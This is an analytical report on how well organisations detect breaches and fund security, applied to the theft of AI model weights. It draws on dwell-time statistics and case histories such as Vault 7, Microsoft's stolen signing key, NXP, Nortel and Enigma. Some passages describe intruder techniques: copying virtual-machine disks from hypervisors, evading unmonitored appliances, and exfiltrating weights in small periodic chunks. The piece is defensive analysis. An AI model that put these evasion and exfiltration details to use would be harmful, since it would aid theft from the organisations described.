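### Spending after failures and in quiet years

In Healy and Malhotra's county data, relief spending rose with disaster damage, but preparedness spending did not, on average, change significantly.

Exceptionally shocking disasters may be different. In January 2005 California's water department published a warning about flood danger in the Central Valley, but large-scale action came only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. In 2006, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of borrowing for flood control, including many in places that the new levees would not protect. California had learned from another state's loss. An AI developer might likewise learn from a theft at a competitor, but not if the competitor never discovers the theft or keeps it secret.

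The effect can fade quickly. In late 2006, 30% of New Orleans residents named repairs to levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By the middle of 2008, only 2% of the city's voters called hurricane protection their top concern. The different questions may account for part of the drop, and residents may have worried less because repairs had progressed. These explanations apply less easily to an older case. After Hurricane Betsy struck New Orleans in 1965, the federal government began an expanded programme of flood defences, which it planned to finish by 1978. It later moved the date to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina arrived.

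A more visible danger can also draw money away from preparedness. Federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person before the 2000 election to $0.53 before the 2004 election. Disasters had caused heavy damage in both periods, so quiet years don't explain the fall. Healy and Malhotra attribute it to a shift in priorities towards terrorism after the September 2001 attacks. An AI developer that suffered a ransomware attack might similarly increase its total security budget while spending less on protecting its weights.

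The evidence on companies is thinner. The four breached companies that Gordon and colleagues studied raised their security spending soon afterwards, but four cases chosen because of their breaches cannot show how much of the increase would have happened anyway, or whether it lasted. A better test would follow the budgets of many companies, breached and unbreached, for years, as Healy and Malhotra did with counties. This would be difficult because companies seldom publish their security budgets. For now, the claim that these budgets shrink in quiet years rests mainly on experiments and analogies with public spending.

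### When fear of blame leads to too much protection

Organisations spent enormous sums preparing for Y2K, a danger that had not yet done much harm, which is evidence against the view that they habitually neglect prevention. Quiggin attributes the spending to how people expected others to assign blame. A manager who proposed fixing systems only when they failed would get little credit for saving money, but would face blame if something broke. Proposing to repair everything carried almost no risk, because people would credit the repairs if the new year passed quietly. The possibility that successful prevention may look wasteful afterwards does not deter managers who expect no punishment for waste.

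The threat of lawsuits strengthened this effect. Quiggin argues that American juries are especially hard on organisations that knowingly ignore a small risk, which helps explain why English-speaking countries reacted most strongly. The spending figures fit this explanation poorly. Sweden ranked first in the Cooperation Center's index, and the Senate committee notes that some analysts believed Denmark and the Netherlands had spent about as much per person as the United States. Dependence on computers probably explains more of the difference between countries than lawsuits do. Fear of blame could still have mattered in all of them, since people can lose their jobs without a lawsuit.

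After the event, a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives concluded that the government had not wasted the more than $8 billion it spent. Computerworld's *Congress* (2000) reports that the subcommittee took the large sums spent by private companies as a sign that the work was needed. But if the companies also spent the money because they feared blame, their spending is weak evidence of how large the danger was.

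A small extension of the earlier spending model shows when blame leads to too much security. Suppose a manager sets the budget and weighs a discovered theft *m* times as heavily, relative to spending, as the company weighs any theft. An undiscovered theft costs the manager nothing. The manager's budget then differs from the right one by

$$\frac{\ln(md)}{k}$$

where a positive result means too much spending. Say blame makes a discovered theft four times as important to the manager (*m* = 4), and each $10 million halves the risk. If the company discovers every theft, the manager spends $20 million too much. If it discovers a quarter of them, the two effects cancel out and the budget is right. If it discovers one in eight, the manager spends $10 million too little, despite the fear of blame. It makes no difference whether the manager understands that most thefts stay hidden, because only the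 known ones lead to blame.

The failure also has to become known while the person responsible can still face consequences for it. Y2K had a fixed date, so most managers who made the decisions in 1999 would still be in their jobs in January 2000. A theft of weights might come to light years later, after the executive who rejected a stricter policy has moved to another company. People must also believe that someone could have prevented the failure. Quiggin notes that, except in embedded chips, Y2K faults could be completely repaired, though this was very expensive. A developer that loses its weights to a leading intelligence service can point out that in 2024 RAND considered the highest of its own security levels out of reach.

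Phillimore and Davison observe in *A precautionary tale* that the corporations and governments that championed precautions against Y2K routinely oppose similar caution about global warming. Part of the reason may be that each computer system had an owner who would be held responsible if it failed on a known date, whereas the damage from one company's emissions is spread across the world and over decades.

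The threat of blame can motivate precautions even without a known failure, if outsiders check the precautions themselves. Thomas reports that by 1997 most audit firms had warned clients that they could not approve their accounts without proof that critical systems were ready for the year 2000. The warnings led to a rush of repairs and replacements before most systems had failed. They also led to waste, because some suppliers who wanted to sell upgrades refused to certify equipment that they knew contained no clock. Customers or regulators who inspect an AI developer's security could create the same pressure, but the developer might then buy whatever is easiest to certify.

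Managers who are blamed only for thefts that are discovered also have a reason not to look for them. In an earlier example, a developer's improvements halved its rate of theft but tripled its rate of known thefts, from 3% to 9% a year. If every known theft endangered the security chief's job, the improvements would triple that danger too. The chief's job would be safer if the developer improved prevention and left monitoring unchanged, unless superiors also blamed the chief for failing to look.

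## Breach statistics: how long intruders stay and who finds them

Too few thefts of model weights are known for anyone to calculate how long they usually go undetected. The closest substitute is data on intrusions into companies in general. Mandiant has published the median dwell time (how long an intruder is present before being detected) from its investigations for every year since 2011, but those investigations cover only clients that knew or suspected they had an intruder.

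In the cases Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 in 2024. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Koreans who had taken remote computing jobs under false identities. Some of these workers went unnoticed for more than a year, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. The longer figures are especially relevant to AI developers because states and insiders are among the attackers most likely to want their weights.

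Even 14 days would be long enough to copy a terabyte of weights at a megabyte per second.

### Who finds the intruder

Mandiant reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of the 2025 cases, up from 43% the year before. Outsiders alerted the victim in 34% of cases, down from 43%, and the attackers did so in the remaining 14%. Intrusions that outsiders reported had usually lasted longer.

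| Year | Median, all cases | Median when the victim found the intrusion | Median when outsiders reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 101 days | 57.5 days | 186 days |
| 2020 | 24 days | 12 days | 73 days |
| 2024 | 11 days | 10 days | 26 days |
| 2025 | 14 days | about 9 days | 25 days |

The 2017 figures come from Mandiant's *M-Trends 2018* (2018) and the 2020 figures from SecurityWeek's *Breaches Detected Faster, But Ransomware Surge a Major Factor*. The last column may not use the same definition throughout. For 2024, *M-Trends 2025* (Kutscher, 2025) gives 26 days for reports by outsiders and, separately, 5 days for messages from the attackers. Help Net Security gives 11 days for external notification in the same year, possibly because it combines the two. Its reported rise from 11 days to 25 in 2025 is therefore hard to compare with the 26 days in the table.

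The share of intrusions discovered internally can rise while detection gets worse. Suppose 100 intrusions are divided as in 2025, with 52 found by the victim, 34 reported by outsiders and 14 revealed by the attackers. If outsiders stopped sending warnings and the victims never found those 34 intrusions, the internal share would rise from 52% to 79% (52 of 66), even though a third fewer intrusions would be discovered.

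### The fall since 2011

The overall median has dropped enormously since 2011, when it was more than a year.

| Year | Median | Year | Median | Year | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 416 days | 2016 | 99 days | 2021 | 21 days |
| 2012 | 243 days | 2017 | 101 days | 2022 | 16 days |
| 2013 | 229 days | 2018 | 78 days | 2023 | 10 days |
| 2014 | 205 days | 2019 | 56 days | 2024 | 11 days |
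| 2015 | 146 days | 2020 | 24 days | 2025 | 14 days |

The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from SecurityWeek, and the later ones from Mandiant and Kutscher. Mandiant called the rise in 2024 the first since it began the reports in 2010, but there was also a small rise in 2017. Some reporting periods also differ in length. The 2021 figure, for example, covers 15 months.

### How a median hides long intrusions

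If victims discovered 85 of 100 investigated intrusions within ten days and the other 15 after 122 days, the median time to discovery would be ten days or less. It would be the same if those 15 discoveries had taken three years each, because a median depends only on the middle values.

If the 85 short intrusions lasted five days on average, the mean for all 100 is about 23 days, and the 15 long ones account for 81% of the days intruders spent inside. A developer that worries mainly about patient intruders would learn very little from the median.

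Ransomware lowers the median dwell time because the attackers want the victim to know about the intrusion. In Mandiant's 2020 cases, the median was 5 days for ransomware and 45 days for other intrusions. Ransomware grew from 14% of cases in 2019 to 25% in 2020, while the overall median fell from 56 days to 24. Mandiant called this growth a major factor in the decline.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much the growth of ransomware lowered the median. SecurityWeek reports that 78% of the ransomware intrusions lasted 30 days or less. If about three quarters ended within 24 days, interpolation suggests that the 2020 median would have been about 33 days had ransomware stayed at 14% of cases. The growth of ransomware would then explain about 9 of the 32 days by which the median fell. The rest must have come from other causes, such as better detection, faster attackers or a different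 set of clients.

Attackers other than ransomware gangs also contact their victims. Ransomware made up 13% of the 2025 cases, according to Help Net Security, and attackers informed the victim in 44% of those. That is about 6% of all cases, less than half of the 14% that attackers revealed. Most of the rest were probably attempts to extort money over stolen data. In September 2025, for instance, criminals sent emails claiming to have taken documents from companies that used an Oracle business program. Mandiant found evidence that the break-ins had begun by August.

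### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a program that lets an intruder keep returning to a network. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes its use against American organisations, including law firms and companies that provide software over the internet. Mandiant began responding to these intrusions in March 2025. Google attributes them to a group linked to China (iTnews, *Stealthy, persistent "BRICKSTORM" spying backdoor found in network infrastructure*). The intruders had been inside the networks for an average of 393 days.

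They stayed hidden partly by choosing equipment that few people watch. Companies usually install monitoring software on laptops and servers, but it cannot run on many network appliances or on many hypervisors, the programs that run several virtual computers on one physical machine. Kutscher writes that BRICKSTORM often survives a reboot and a standard clean-up. Some copies also had a timer that delayed their activity for months, according to iTnews.

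An intruder who controls a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can copy a virtual machine's entire disk without logging in to that machine. Mandiant describes attackers who extracted password databases this way, where security software inside the virtual machine could not detect it. An AI developer that monitored only the virtual machines holding its weights could miss a copy made the same way, although terabytes of weights would take longer to move out than a password database.

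Most victims did not keep logs long enough to reconstruct what had happened. If a company keeps logs for 90 days and discovers an intruder after 393, it has no logs from roughly the first 303 days, or 77% of the intrusion. It cannot establish how the intruder got in, and evidence of any files copied in that time may be gone.

Mandiant recommends keeping the administrative logs of network devices for at least a year. A year of logs would be a large improvement, but it is still four weeks shorter than the average BRICKSTORM stay. Mandiant also advises sending the logs to a central store immediately, so that the intruder cannot erase them.

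The American cybersecurity agency CISA investigated one of these intrusions. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) dates the intruders' lasting access to April 2024. They kept it for more than 16 months, until at least 3 September 2025, according to the agency's report as quoted in Security Affairs' *BRICKSTORM backdoor exposed*. They also exported cryptographic keys from a server that manages logins.

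### Intrusions missing from the data

Dwell-time statistics include only intrusions that someone eventually finds. Mandiant's median for 2025 was 14 days, and it would have been the same if its clients had suffered twice as many intrusions and never discovered the additional ones.

The statistics also leave out intrusions that somebody will find later. Suppose 100 intrusions begin each year, evenly spaced, and victims discover 80 of them after 10 days and 20 after 400 days. At the end of the year, an analyst studying the intrusions that began that year will see about 78 of the short ones and none of the long ones, so the longest dwell time in the data will be 10 days.

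M-Trends avoids part of this problem because it groups cases by when Mandiant investigated them, so the 2025 figures include intrusions that began in earlier years. If the number of intrusions stayed constant, each year's investigations would contain the right proportion of long ones. But if the number of long intrusions grows by 50% a year, those discovered after 400 days began when 36% fewer were starting, so the statistics will understate how many are starting now.

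When Google published its findings on the BRICKSTORM campaign in September 2025, it expected companies to keep discovering traces of it for at least another two years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. The average of 393 days therefore covers only intrusions discovered by then, and later discoveries could raise it.

If the delay between intrusion and discovery is stable, an analyst can estimate how many intrusions have yet to be discovered, much as insurers estimate how many claims customers have yet to file. If 60% of the intrusions that are eventually discovered are found within a year, then 60 discoveries in the first year imply about 40 more to come. The estimate leaves out intrusions that will never be discovered, and it fails if new attackers hide better than the old ones did.

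Mandiant's cases also leave out some quick discoveries, because a company that catches an intruder within an hour may handle it without hiring Mandiant. The cases could therefore make companies look slower at detecting intruders than they are.

Security firms' clients differ enough that their figures can move in opposite directions. In 2021 Mandiant's median fell from 24 days to 21, while that of another firm, Sophos, rose from 11 to 15. Sophos suggests that the rise came from criminals who break in, wait quietly and sell the access to others. Among its customers with 250 employees or fewer, intruders stayed for about 51 days on average. Infosecurity Magazine's *Median Dwell Time for Hackers Drops to 49 Days* gives the 2016 median from the security firm Trustwave, which was about half of Mandiant's 99 days.

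### What dwell time says about detection probability

Let *h* be the share of intrusions that nobody will ever discover, and let *F(t)* be the share of the others that somebody discovers within a time *t*. The chance that an intrusion comes to light within that time is

$$P(\text{discovered within } t) = (1-h)\,F(t)$$

Dwell times provide information about *F* but none about *h*. The median for espionage is 122 days, so *F* is one half at about four months. If every espionage intrusion eventually comes to light, half do so within four months. If half never come to light, 25% of all espionage intrusions do so within four months, and if nine in ten never do, 5% do. The median would be 122 days in all three cases.

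The median still sets an upper limit on how many intrusions are discovered early. If Mandiant's cases are typical, victims learn of at most half of espionage intrusions within four months, whatever the value of *h*. A developer that expects to discover a spy within weeks would need a reason to think it is much better at this than Mandiant's clients. If espionage is growing, the limit would be lower, because the data would be missing recent long intrusions that haven't been discovered yet. Quick discoveries that were never reported to Mandiant would raise it.

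Discovering an intrusion also does not count towards the detection probability *d* unless the owner learns that someone copied the weights. Suppose half of all espionage intrusions eventually come to light, and the victim can establish what the intruder took in half of those. The chance of discovering a theft within four months of the break-in is then one in eight. According to SecurityWeek, 40% of the incidents Mandiant investigated in 2025 involved data theft. Some of the remaining 60% may have involved theft that investigators could not confirm.

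Early discoveries also complicate the comparison, because they shorten the median dwell time without affecting *d*, which applies only to thefts that succeed. A company that finds an intruder on the third day, before the intruder has copied anything, has prevented a theft. A developer could become very good at stopping intruders early and remain poor at noticing the few who get the weights.

### Estimating how many intrusions stay hidden

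The ecologists' method of comparing repeated searches might also work for intrusions. It would need two independent lists, such as intrusions that companies found themselves and intrusions that outsiders found, and the number that appear on both. The M-Trends percentages do not show this overlap because M-Trends classifies each case only by who found it first. Even with the overlap, the estimate would miss the best-hidden intruders.

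Investigators sometimes find intruders by accident while looking for others. *M-Trends 2022* (Kutscher, 2022) reports that a quarter of Mandiant's investigations found more than one distinct group of attackers in the same network. In one case, investigators looking into criminals who were using a company's computers to mine cryptocurrency also found two state-backed groups, which the company might not have discovered otherwise.

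It is tempting to conclude that a quarter of all corporate networks contain an intruder nobody has noticed. That would require three assumptions:

- The additional groups were unknown to the victim before the investigation.
- They had broken in independently. Some attackers work together, and Help Net Security reports that one group handed its access to another in 9% of the 2025 investigations, up from 4% in 2022.
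- Networks with one known intruder are no easier to break into than other networks. This is unlikely, since the same unlocked door can admit several groups.

The second and third assumptions probably make the estimate too high. But it could also be too low, because investigators who find a second group may still miss a third. The figure is better evidence that hidden intruders are common in breached networks than of how common they are in other networks.

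Ransomware offers another check. Nearly every victim of a completed attack eventually knows about it, so the total number of such attacks is less uncertain than it is for espionage. In Mandiant's 2025 ransomware cases, victims were the first to find the intrusion in 41% and outsiders in 15%. In the other 44%, the attackers told the victims. This suggests that victims or outsiders notice a fairly noisy intruder on their own a little more than half the time.

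That number could be too high or too low as an estimate for quiet theft. Some victims in the 41% presumably noticed only because their files had stopped opening, which wouldn't happen if a thief merely copied them. A careful spy would presumably also be harder to notice than a ransomware gang. But the ransom demand ended the search early, and some victims might otherwise have found the intruder a month later.

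Tarre (2026), in *Ransomware victims spot attacks only after data theft*, reports a survey by ExtraHop of more than 1,800 security and computing managers at organisations with over 1,000 employees. Of the ransomware victims, 49% detected the attack only after the attackers had stolen data. ExtraHop sells network-monitoring products, so it has a commercial interest in showing that companies detect attacks late, but its figure is fairly close to what one would expect from Mandiant's cases.

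Surveys have the same difficulty with quieter attacks as investigators do. The British government's survey for 2025/2026 includes businesses that never hired an investigator, so it avoids the bias in Mandiant's choice of cases. But respondents could report only the breaches they had identified, so a company that had not noticed a BRICKSTORM intruder would have truthfully answered that it knew of no breach.

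### Whether shorter dwell times show better detection

In 2022 Kutscher concluded that organisations were detecting attacks faster, because the median time intruders went undetected had fallen from 24 days to 21. Urgent Communications' *Most initial infections in cyberattacks come via exploits, supply-chain compromises* gives this some support, reporting that the median for cases other than ransomware also fell in 2021, from 45 days to 36. An increase in ransomware cannot explain that second fall, because the figure excludes ransomware cases.

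Companies probably discover many kinds of intrusion sooner than they did fifteen years ago. Ransomware made up 14% of Mandiant's cases in 2019 and 13% in 2025, yet the median time to discovery across all cases fell from 56 days to 14. Ransomware also can't explain the much larger fall between 2011 and 2016, unless it made up a far greater share of cases then than in 2019.

But attackers have also become faster, and a ransomware attack's dwell time ends when the ransom note appears. Where one group broke in and passed its access to another, the median delay before the hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. If criminals need four days to do what once took them three weeks, dwell times will fall even without better monitoring. Steven Stone of Mandiant said of the 2021 data that companies may have found ransomware quickly only because it had already activated.

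Splunk's *Ransomware in 2026* attributes most of the fall in ransomware dwell times to better detection. It compares a median of 4 days for Sophos's ransomware cases in 2025 with a median of 16 days for all of Mandiant's cases in 2022, and places ransomware at the higher end of Mandiant's range. But in 2020 and 2021, ransomware was at the lower end of Mandiant's range, with a typical dwell time of about five days. Most of the apparent improvement could therefore come from comparing different companies' figures for different kinds of case.

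Detection seems to have improved in only some regions in 2020. The median time intruders stayed fell from 60 days to 17 in the Americas, but rose from 54 to 66 in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and from 54 to 76 in the Asia-Pacific region. Ransomware made up more than 27% of cases in the Americas and became less common in the Asia-Pacific region. The share of cases in which victims found the intruder before anyone else did has not risen steadily. It was 47% in 2019, 59% in 2020, 43% in 2024 and 52% in 2025, although changes in how Mandiant classified messages from attackers could account for some of this variation.

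Better detection can raise the median dwell time. In the earlier example, victims found 85 of 100 intrusions within ten days and 15 after 122 days. If a new scanning tool then revealed another 80 intruders who had been inside for 400 days, the median would rise from ten days or less to 122, although companies had become better at finding intruders. This effect may have contributed to the rise from 11 days to 14 in 2025. Mandiant attributes that rise to the number of espionage and North Korean worker cases, which could mean that there were more of these intruders or that companies found more of those already there.

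The long fall in dwell times is therefore decent evidence that companies find ordinary intruders sooner, but very weak evidence that they find a larger share of the careful ones. The median would fall just as much if companies cut the time they took to find criminals from fifty days to ten but found no more spies than before.

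## Case histories of thefts that were found late or by chance

Dwell-time statistics don't record what victims believed about their security while the theft was under way. Five cases help to show this. Four are thefts by spies or an insider, and the fifth is the breaking of Germany's Enigma cipher in the Second World War, which gave the Allies a steady supply of secrets without the Germans realising it. Every victim eventually learned the truth, so the cases prove that a loss can stay hidden for years but can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

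| Victim | What the intruder obtained | Time before the victim knew | How the victim found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA | Hacking tools and documents | About a year | WikiLeaks published some of them |
| Microsoft | A key for signing login tokens | Unknown; about two years if the thief took it in 2021 | A customer noticed strange access to its email |
| NXP | Chip designs | Just over two years | Investigators of another company's break-in followed the traffic |
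| Nortel | Research reports, business plans and emails | About four years | An employee discovered the breach |
| German armed forces | The contents of Enigma messages | More than thirty years | The British government announced it |

### The CIA and Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks announced that it had a collection of the CIA's hacking tools, which it called Vault 7. The CIA had not known that anyone had copied them. According to the CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017), an employee had taken the tools in spring 2016, in the largest data loss in the agency's history.

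The task force could say only that the employee took at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, which is between 11.6 million and 2.2 billion pages of text. The range is so wide because the CIA did not monitor what users did on DevLAN, the network that held the tools.

DevLAN was certified and accredited, and it met every CIA requirement of the time. The task force nevertheless called daily security practice "woefully lax". Users shared administrators' passwords and could open old data indefinitely, and no effective controls kept them from copying files to removable drives. The rules did not require monitoring, so a manager who asked whether DevLAN complied with them would have been correctly told that it did.

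The CIA's managers did know about the danger, though. The task force writes that the agency had been too slow to install safeguards "that we knew were necessary" after breaches elsewhere in the government. The CIA protected its main office network early, but it let individual units that wanted speed and special functions run their own "mission systems", such as DevLAN, outside the control of the central computing department. Resource choices and cultural resistance delayed monitoring on those systems, and no single officer had the power to insist on it. This looks like a case of people who saw what security would require and put it off. The published parts of the report, which is heavily redacted, show no sign that anyone took the absence of known thefts as proof of safety.

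The CIA's task force concluded that if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state that kept quiet, "we might still be unaware of the loss". It believed the same of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems. The task force was arguing for more monitoring, so it had some reason to stress this point, but the point is hard to dispute because the CIA failed to notice the theft by itself in the year it had to do so.

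Some traces of the copying did survive. A reader's comment on Schneier (2020), *Theft of CIA's "Vault Seven" Hacking Tools*, quotes the blog emptywheel on the trial of the accused employee. The government's evidence included his use of outside discs and drives at his workstation and his copying of a backup file that was several months old. Investigators could find such traces once they knew there had been a theft, but nobody had a particular reason to look before then.

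The task force recommended separating the most sensitive tools from each other and limiting each to the people who needed it. It also criticised the unit that built the tools for having no plan to limit the damage if they leaked. The Washington Post, which Schneier quotes, reported that the CIA had to shut down some intelligence operations because of the leak.

Outsiders know these details largely by luck. Senator Ron Wyden's office says in *Wyden Questions Intelligence Community Cybersecurity Following Damning CIA Report* that he obtained the redacted report from the Justice Department after it became evidence in court. Intelligence agencies have presumably investigated other thefts that never led to a trial.

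### Microsoft's signing key

Many email services check logins with a token, a digital pass signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make valid tokens for any account it covers. As with model weights, a thief can copy the key without disturbing the original.

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key to read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The group downloaded about 60,000 messages from the US State Department alone. The fullest account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and industry experts.

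The State Department discovered the intrusion. It had paid Microsoft extra for a detailed log of access to its mailboxes, and its analysts had used the log to build an alarm, called Big Yellow Taxi, that flagged departures from the usual pattern. The alarm went off in June 2023. There had been false alarms before, and the activity could have been innocent, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft on 16 June. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought the same log, and only Microsoft could identify most of those victims. If the State Department had not paid for the log, the group might have gone on reading the victims' mail for much longer.

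Microsoft first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into users' devices. The company took ten days to realise that they were signing tokens with one of its own keys, which dated from 2016.

Microsoft does not know when or how the group got the key. The company drew up 46 hypotheses and was still investigating them nine months later. It suspects a link to an intrusion between April and August 2021, when the same group entered its corporate network through the laptop of an engineer at a company Microsoft had bought. If the group took the key then, the theft went undetected for about two years.

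Microsoft had thought its keys were well protected. Its *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023) described a "highly isolated and restricted production environment" that keys were never supposed to leave. It also gave a probable cause of the theft. A system crashed in April 2021 and produced a snapshot of its memory, which staff moved to a less protected network because they believed it contained no keys. The Storm-0558 group probably found the key there. Microsoft had no logs of the theft itself because it had not kept them long enough.

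Microsoft had not found any snapshot containing the key to support this explanation. The Cyber Safety Review Board reports that the company realised this soon after publishing the explanation but did not correct it until March 2024, six months later. Until then, customers could reasonably believe that Microsoft had found and closed the way in.

The age of the key is good evidence of feedback asymmetry. Providers replace signing keys regularly so that a stolen one soon stops working, and Microsoft had planned to retire this one in March 2021. But it replaced keys for consumer accounts by hand, and after a major outage linked to this manual process in 2021, it stopped replacing them altogether. It had no automatic warning about old keys, and this one still worked in 2023. The outage understandably counted for more than the risk of theft, because customers would have noticed it at once, while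 the danger from a five-year-old key was invisible. The managers responsible may not have considered theft at all.

Investigators search for mistakes and usually find some, so hindsight can make almost any victim look careless. The Board partly avoided this problem by comparing Microsoft with other cloud companies, which had controls that Microsoft lacked. Google, for example, rebuilt its login system after intruders broke in during a 2009 campaign called Operation Aurora, and where possible it now records each token it issues so that it can recognise a forgery. Google has linked Storm-0558 to the group behind that campaign. Microsoft had more than thirteen years to learn from this well-known attack on another company, which suggests that a lack of information was only part of its problem.

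Microsoft then made large changes. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) puts the first stage of this work at the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. The company moved its signing keys into specialised hardware, began replacing them automatically and required teams to keep security logs for at least two years. The stolen key was probably not the only reason for the changes, since Russian intruders had also read senior employees' email in a separate breach that Microsoft disclosed in January 2024.

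A two-year log would still have been slightly too short in this case, because in June 2023 it would have gone back only to June 2021, about two months after the suspected intrusion began. The Board recommends keeping such logs for as long as a key is in use and at least two years afterwards. Microsoft's logs now cover the whole life of its current keys, according to TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report*. By July 2026 the company was also relying more on alarms triggered by unusual behaviour, as the State Department's alarm had been. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports more than 350 new detections in all.

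### NXP and Nortel

SC Media's *NXP subjected to years-long hack* describes how a Chinese group called Chimera began breaking into NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, in late 2017. The group tried passwords from earlier breaches, guessed others, and got past NXP's two-step login by changing the phone numbers used for the second step. Techzine reports that the intruders returned every few weeks for new material.

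In the autumn of 2019 the Dutch airline Transavia noticed a break-in to its booking systems. Computable, a Dutch-language technology publication, reports that investigators from the security firm Fox-IT found that the intruders, a group known as Chimera, were also connecting to addresses in Eindhoven, where NXP has its headquarters. When NXP learned of its own intrusion in early 2020, the group had had access for just over two years, about six times Mandiant's median dwell time for espionage. NXP might have found out even later if Chimera had not also attacked Transavia, or had used separate equipment to do it.

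NXP acknowledges that the intruders took intellectual property. Van Gerven reports in *Chinese hackers siphoned data from NXP's network for two years* that the company mentioned the breach in several annual reports and expected no material effect on its business. NXP may well be right, although a listed company has an interest in reassuring its shareholders. A rival needs engineers and a suitable factory to turn a chip design into a product, and by then NXP may be selling something better. If the theft did NXP so little harm, weak protection was not a bad choice from its own point of view, however much the designs helped the thieves.

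Intruders had access to the networks of Nortel, a Canadian telecommunications company, for a decade, and the company knew about them for more than half of that time. They got in by 2000 with the passwords of seven top executives, including the chief executive. Brian Shields, who led the internal investigation, discovered the breach in 2004. Route Fifty's *Hackers roamed Nortel's networks for over 10 years* (2012) reports that five years later he found spyware on laptops that was still sending emails and other sensitive information to servers near Beijing.

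Shields said that Nortel had failed to take adequate measures after 2004, and Datamation's *Chinese Hackers Suspected in Long Term Nortel Breach* reports that the attacks continued intermittently until the company filed for bankruptcy in 2009. Unlike victims of undetected theft, Nortel's managers knew about the breach, but they still did not protect the company properly. They may have underestimated it. *Nortel was penetrated by hackers for decade* (2012) reports that the spyware was so well hidden that Nortel took years to work out how far the intrusion had spread. Managers who discover part of an intrusion can be falsely reassured if they think they have found all of it.

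The evidence on Nortel is weaker than the evidence on the CIA or Microsoft because it comes mainly from one former employee's interview with the Wall Street Journal. China denied involvement, and a consultant at the security firm Sophos warned that the Chinese addresses did not prove who was responsible.

Nortel was also selling off its businesses, and IEEE Spectrum's *Nortel Penetrated by Hackers Since at Least 2000* asks whether the spyware was going to the new owners. A company can inherit an undiscovered intrusion even if its own record is clean. The risk is not just theoretical, since in 2021 Microsoft gave network access to an engineer whose laptop already had an intruder in it.

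### The Enigma inquiries

Germany's armed forces enciphered their radio messages with Enigma machines, whose makers advertised about 15 trillion possible substitutions for each letter. Polish codebreakers worked out the machine's wiring in the 1930s and later passed their methods to Britain and France. From 1940 British codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's main cipher almost continuously, and in 1941 they began reading naval messages too.

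The German military lost ships and submarines in ways that should have made it suspicious. The historian Rebecca Ratcliff writes in *Delusions of Intelligence* that numerous wartime investigations nonetheless concluded that Enigma was secure and that the enemy could not read it regularly. *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), a Times Higher Education review of Ratcliff's book, reports that the Germans found other explanations, blaming spies and loose talk for the sinking of the battleship *Bismarck* and crediting British radar when convoys avoided waiting submarines. In August 1943 an agent inside the US Navy warned that the Americans were reading Enigma messages. The German submarine command logged the warning, but it had little effect.

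The Allies worked hard to keep these other explanations believable. Commanders could act on a decoded message only if a second source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a radio bearing on the target, could also account for what they knew. Reports based on Enigma messages often credited an invented spy called Boniface, so many of their readers did not know the real source.

These precautions made the German investigations much less informative than they seemed. Suppose an investigator initially sees a 20% chance that the enemy has broken the cipher. If the cipher is secure, an inquiry into a loss will find an innocent explanation 90% of the time. If the enemy has broken it and is careless, an inquiry will find one only 30% of the time. Three independent inquiries that all find innocent explanations should reduce the investigator's suspicion to about 1%. But if the enemy has broken the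 cipher and arranges a cover story for most operations, inquiries might find innocent explanations 85% of the time. The same three inquiries should then reduce the suspicion only to 17%. An investigator who ignores the enemy's precautions will feel almost certain that the cipher is secure, even though the inquiries are very weak evidence of that.

The German belief that Enigma was secure outlasted the war by decades. When a Polish book claimed in 1967 that Polish codebreakers had solved Enigma, former German officers dismissed it as "wishful thinking". In 1970 Heinz Bonatz, who had led the German navy's codebreaking service, was still confident. He argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph, and that his own service would have seen signs of it in the Allied messages it decoded. This is a clear example of taking "none detected" for "none happened". The argument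 fails because the Allies did keep quiet, until Britain revealed the secret in 1974, and because the Germans never broke the best British and American cipher machines. They had put little effort into attacking those machines because they considered them unbreakable too.

The Allies trusted their own ciphers less. They set up teams to attack those ciphers and to monitor Allied radio traffic for mistakes, so they could find weaknesses without waiting for the enemy to reveal them.

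The Germans kept improving Enigma even though they were confident in it. In February 1942 the navy introduced a machine with a fourth rotor for its submarines, and Bletchley Park could not read their messages again until December. The Germans had still not discovered that anyone was reading Enigma. Regular improvements can therefore shut out an undetected intruder, at least for a while, and an organisation may make them even when it believes it is secure.

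### How far the cases apply to model weights

The size of a weight file gives developers some protection that NXP and Nortel did not have. The CIA's task force had moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have a folder called Gold, which held the finished versions of the tools, partly because the folder's size made it harder to export. Gold took up several terabytes, about as much as the weights of a frontier model. This is only modest support for RAND's argument that size helps, because Gold was also better protected than the other folders. The task force did not think that size made such a theft impossible, since it estimated that up to 34 terabytes had been stolen in total.

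A thief could also copy the weights in parts. An intruder who returned every three weeks for two years could copy two terabytes by taking about 58 gigabytes on each visit, less than a third of the lowest estimate of the data taken in Vault 7. This would work less well for weights than it did for chip designs, because a few stolen designs are useful by themselves, while part of a weight file is nearly useless without the rest. The developer may also have replaced the model before the thief finishes. A weight thief therefore has more reason to hurry, which should make unusual traffic easier to notice if someone is monitoring for it.

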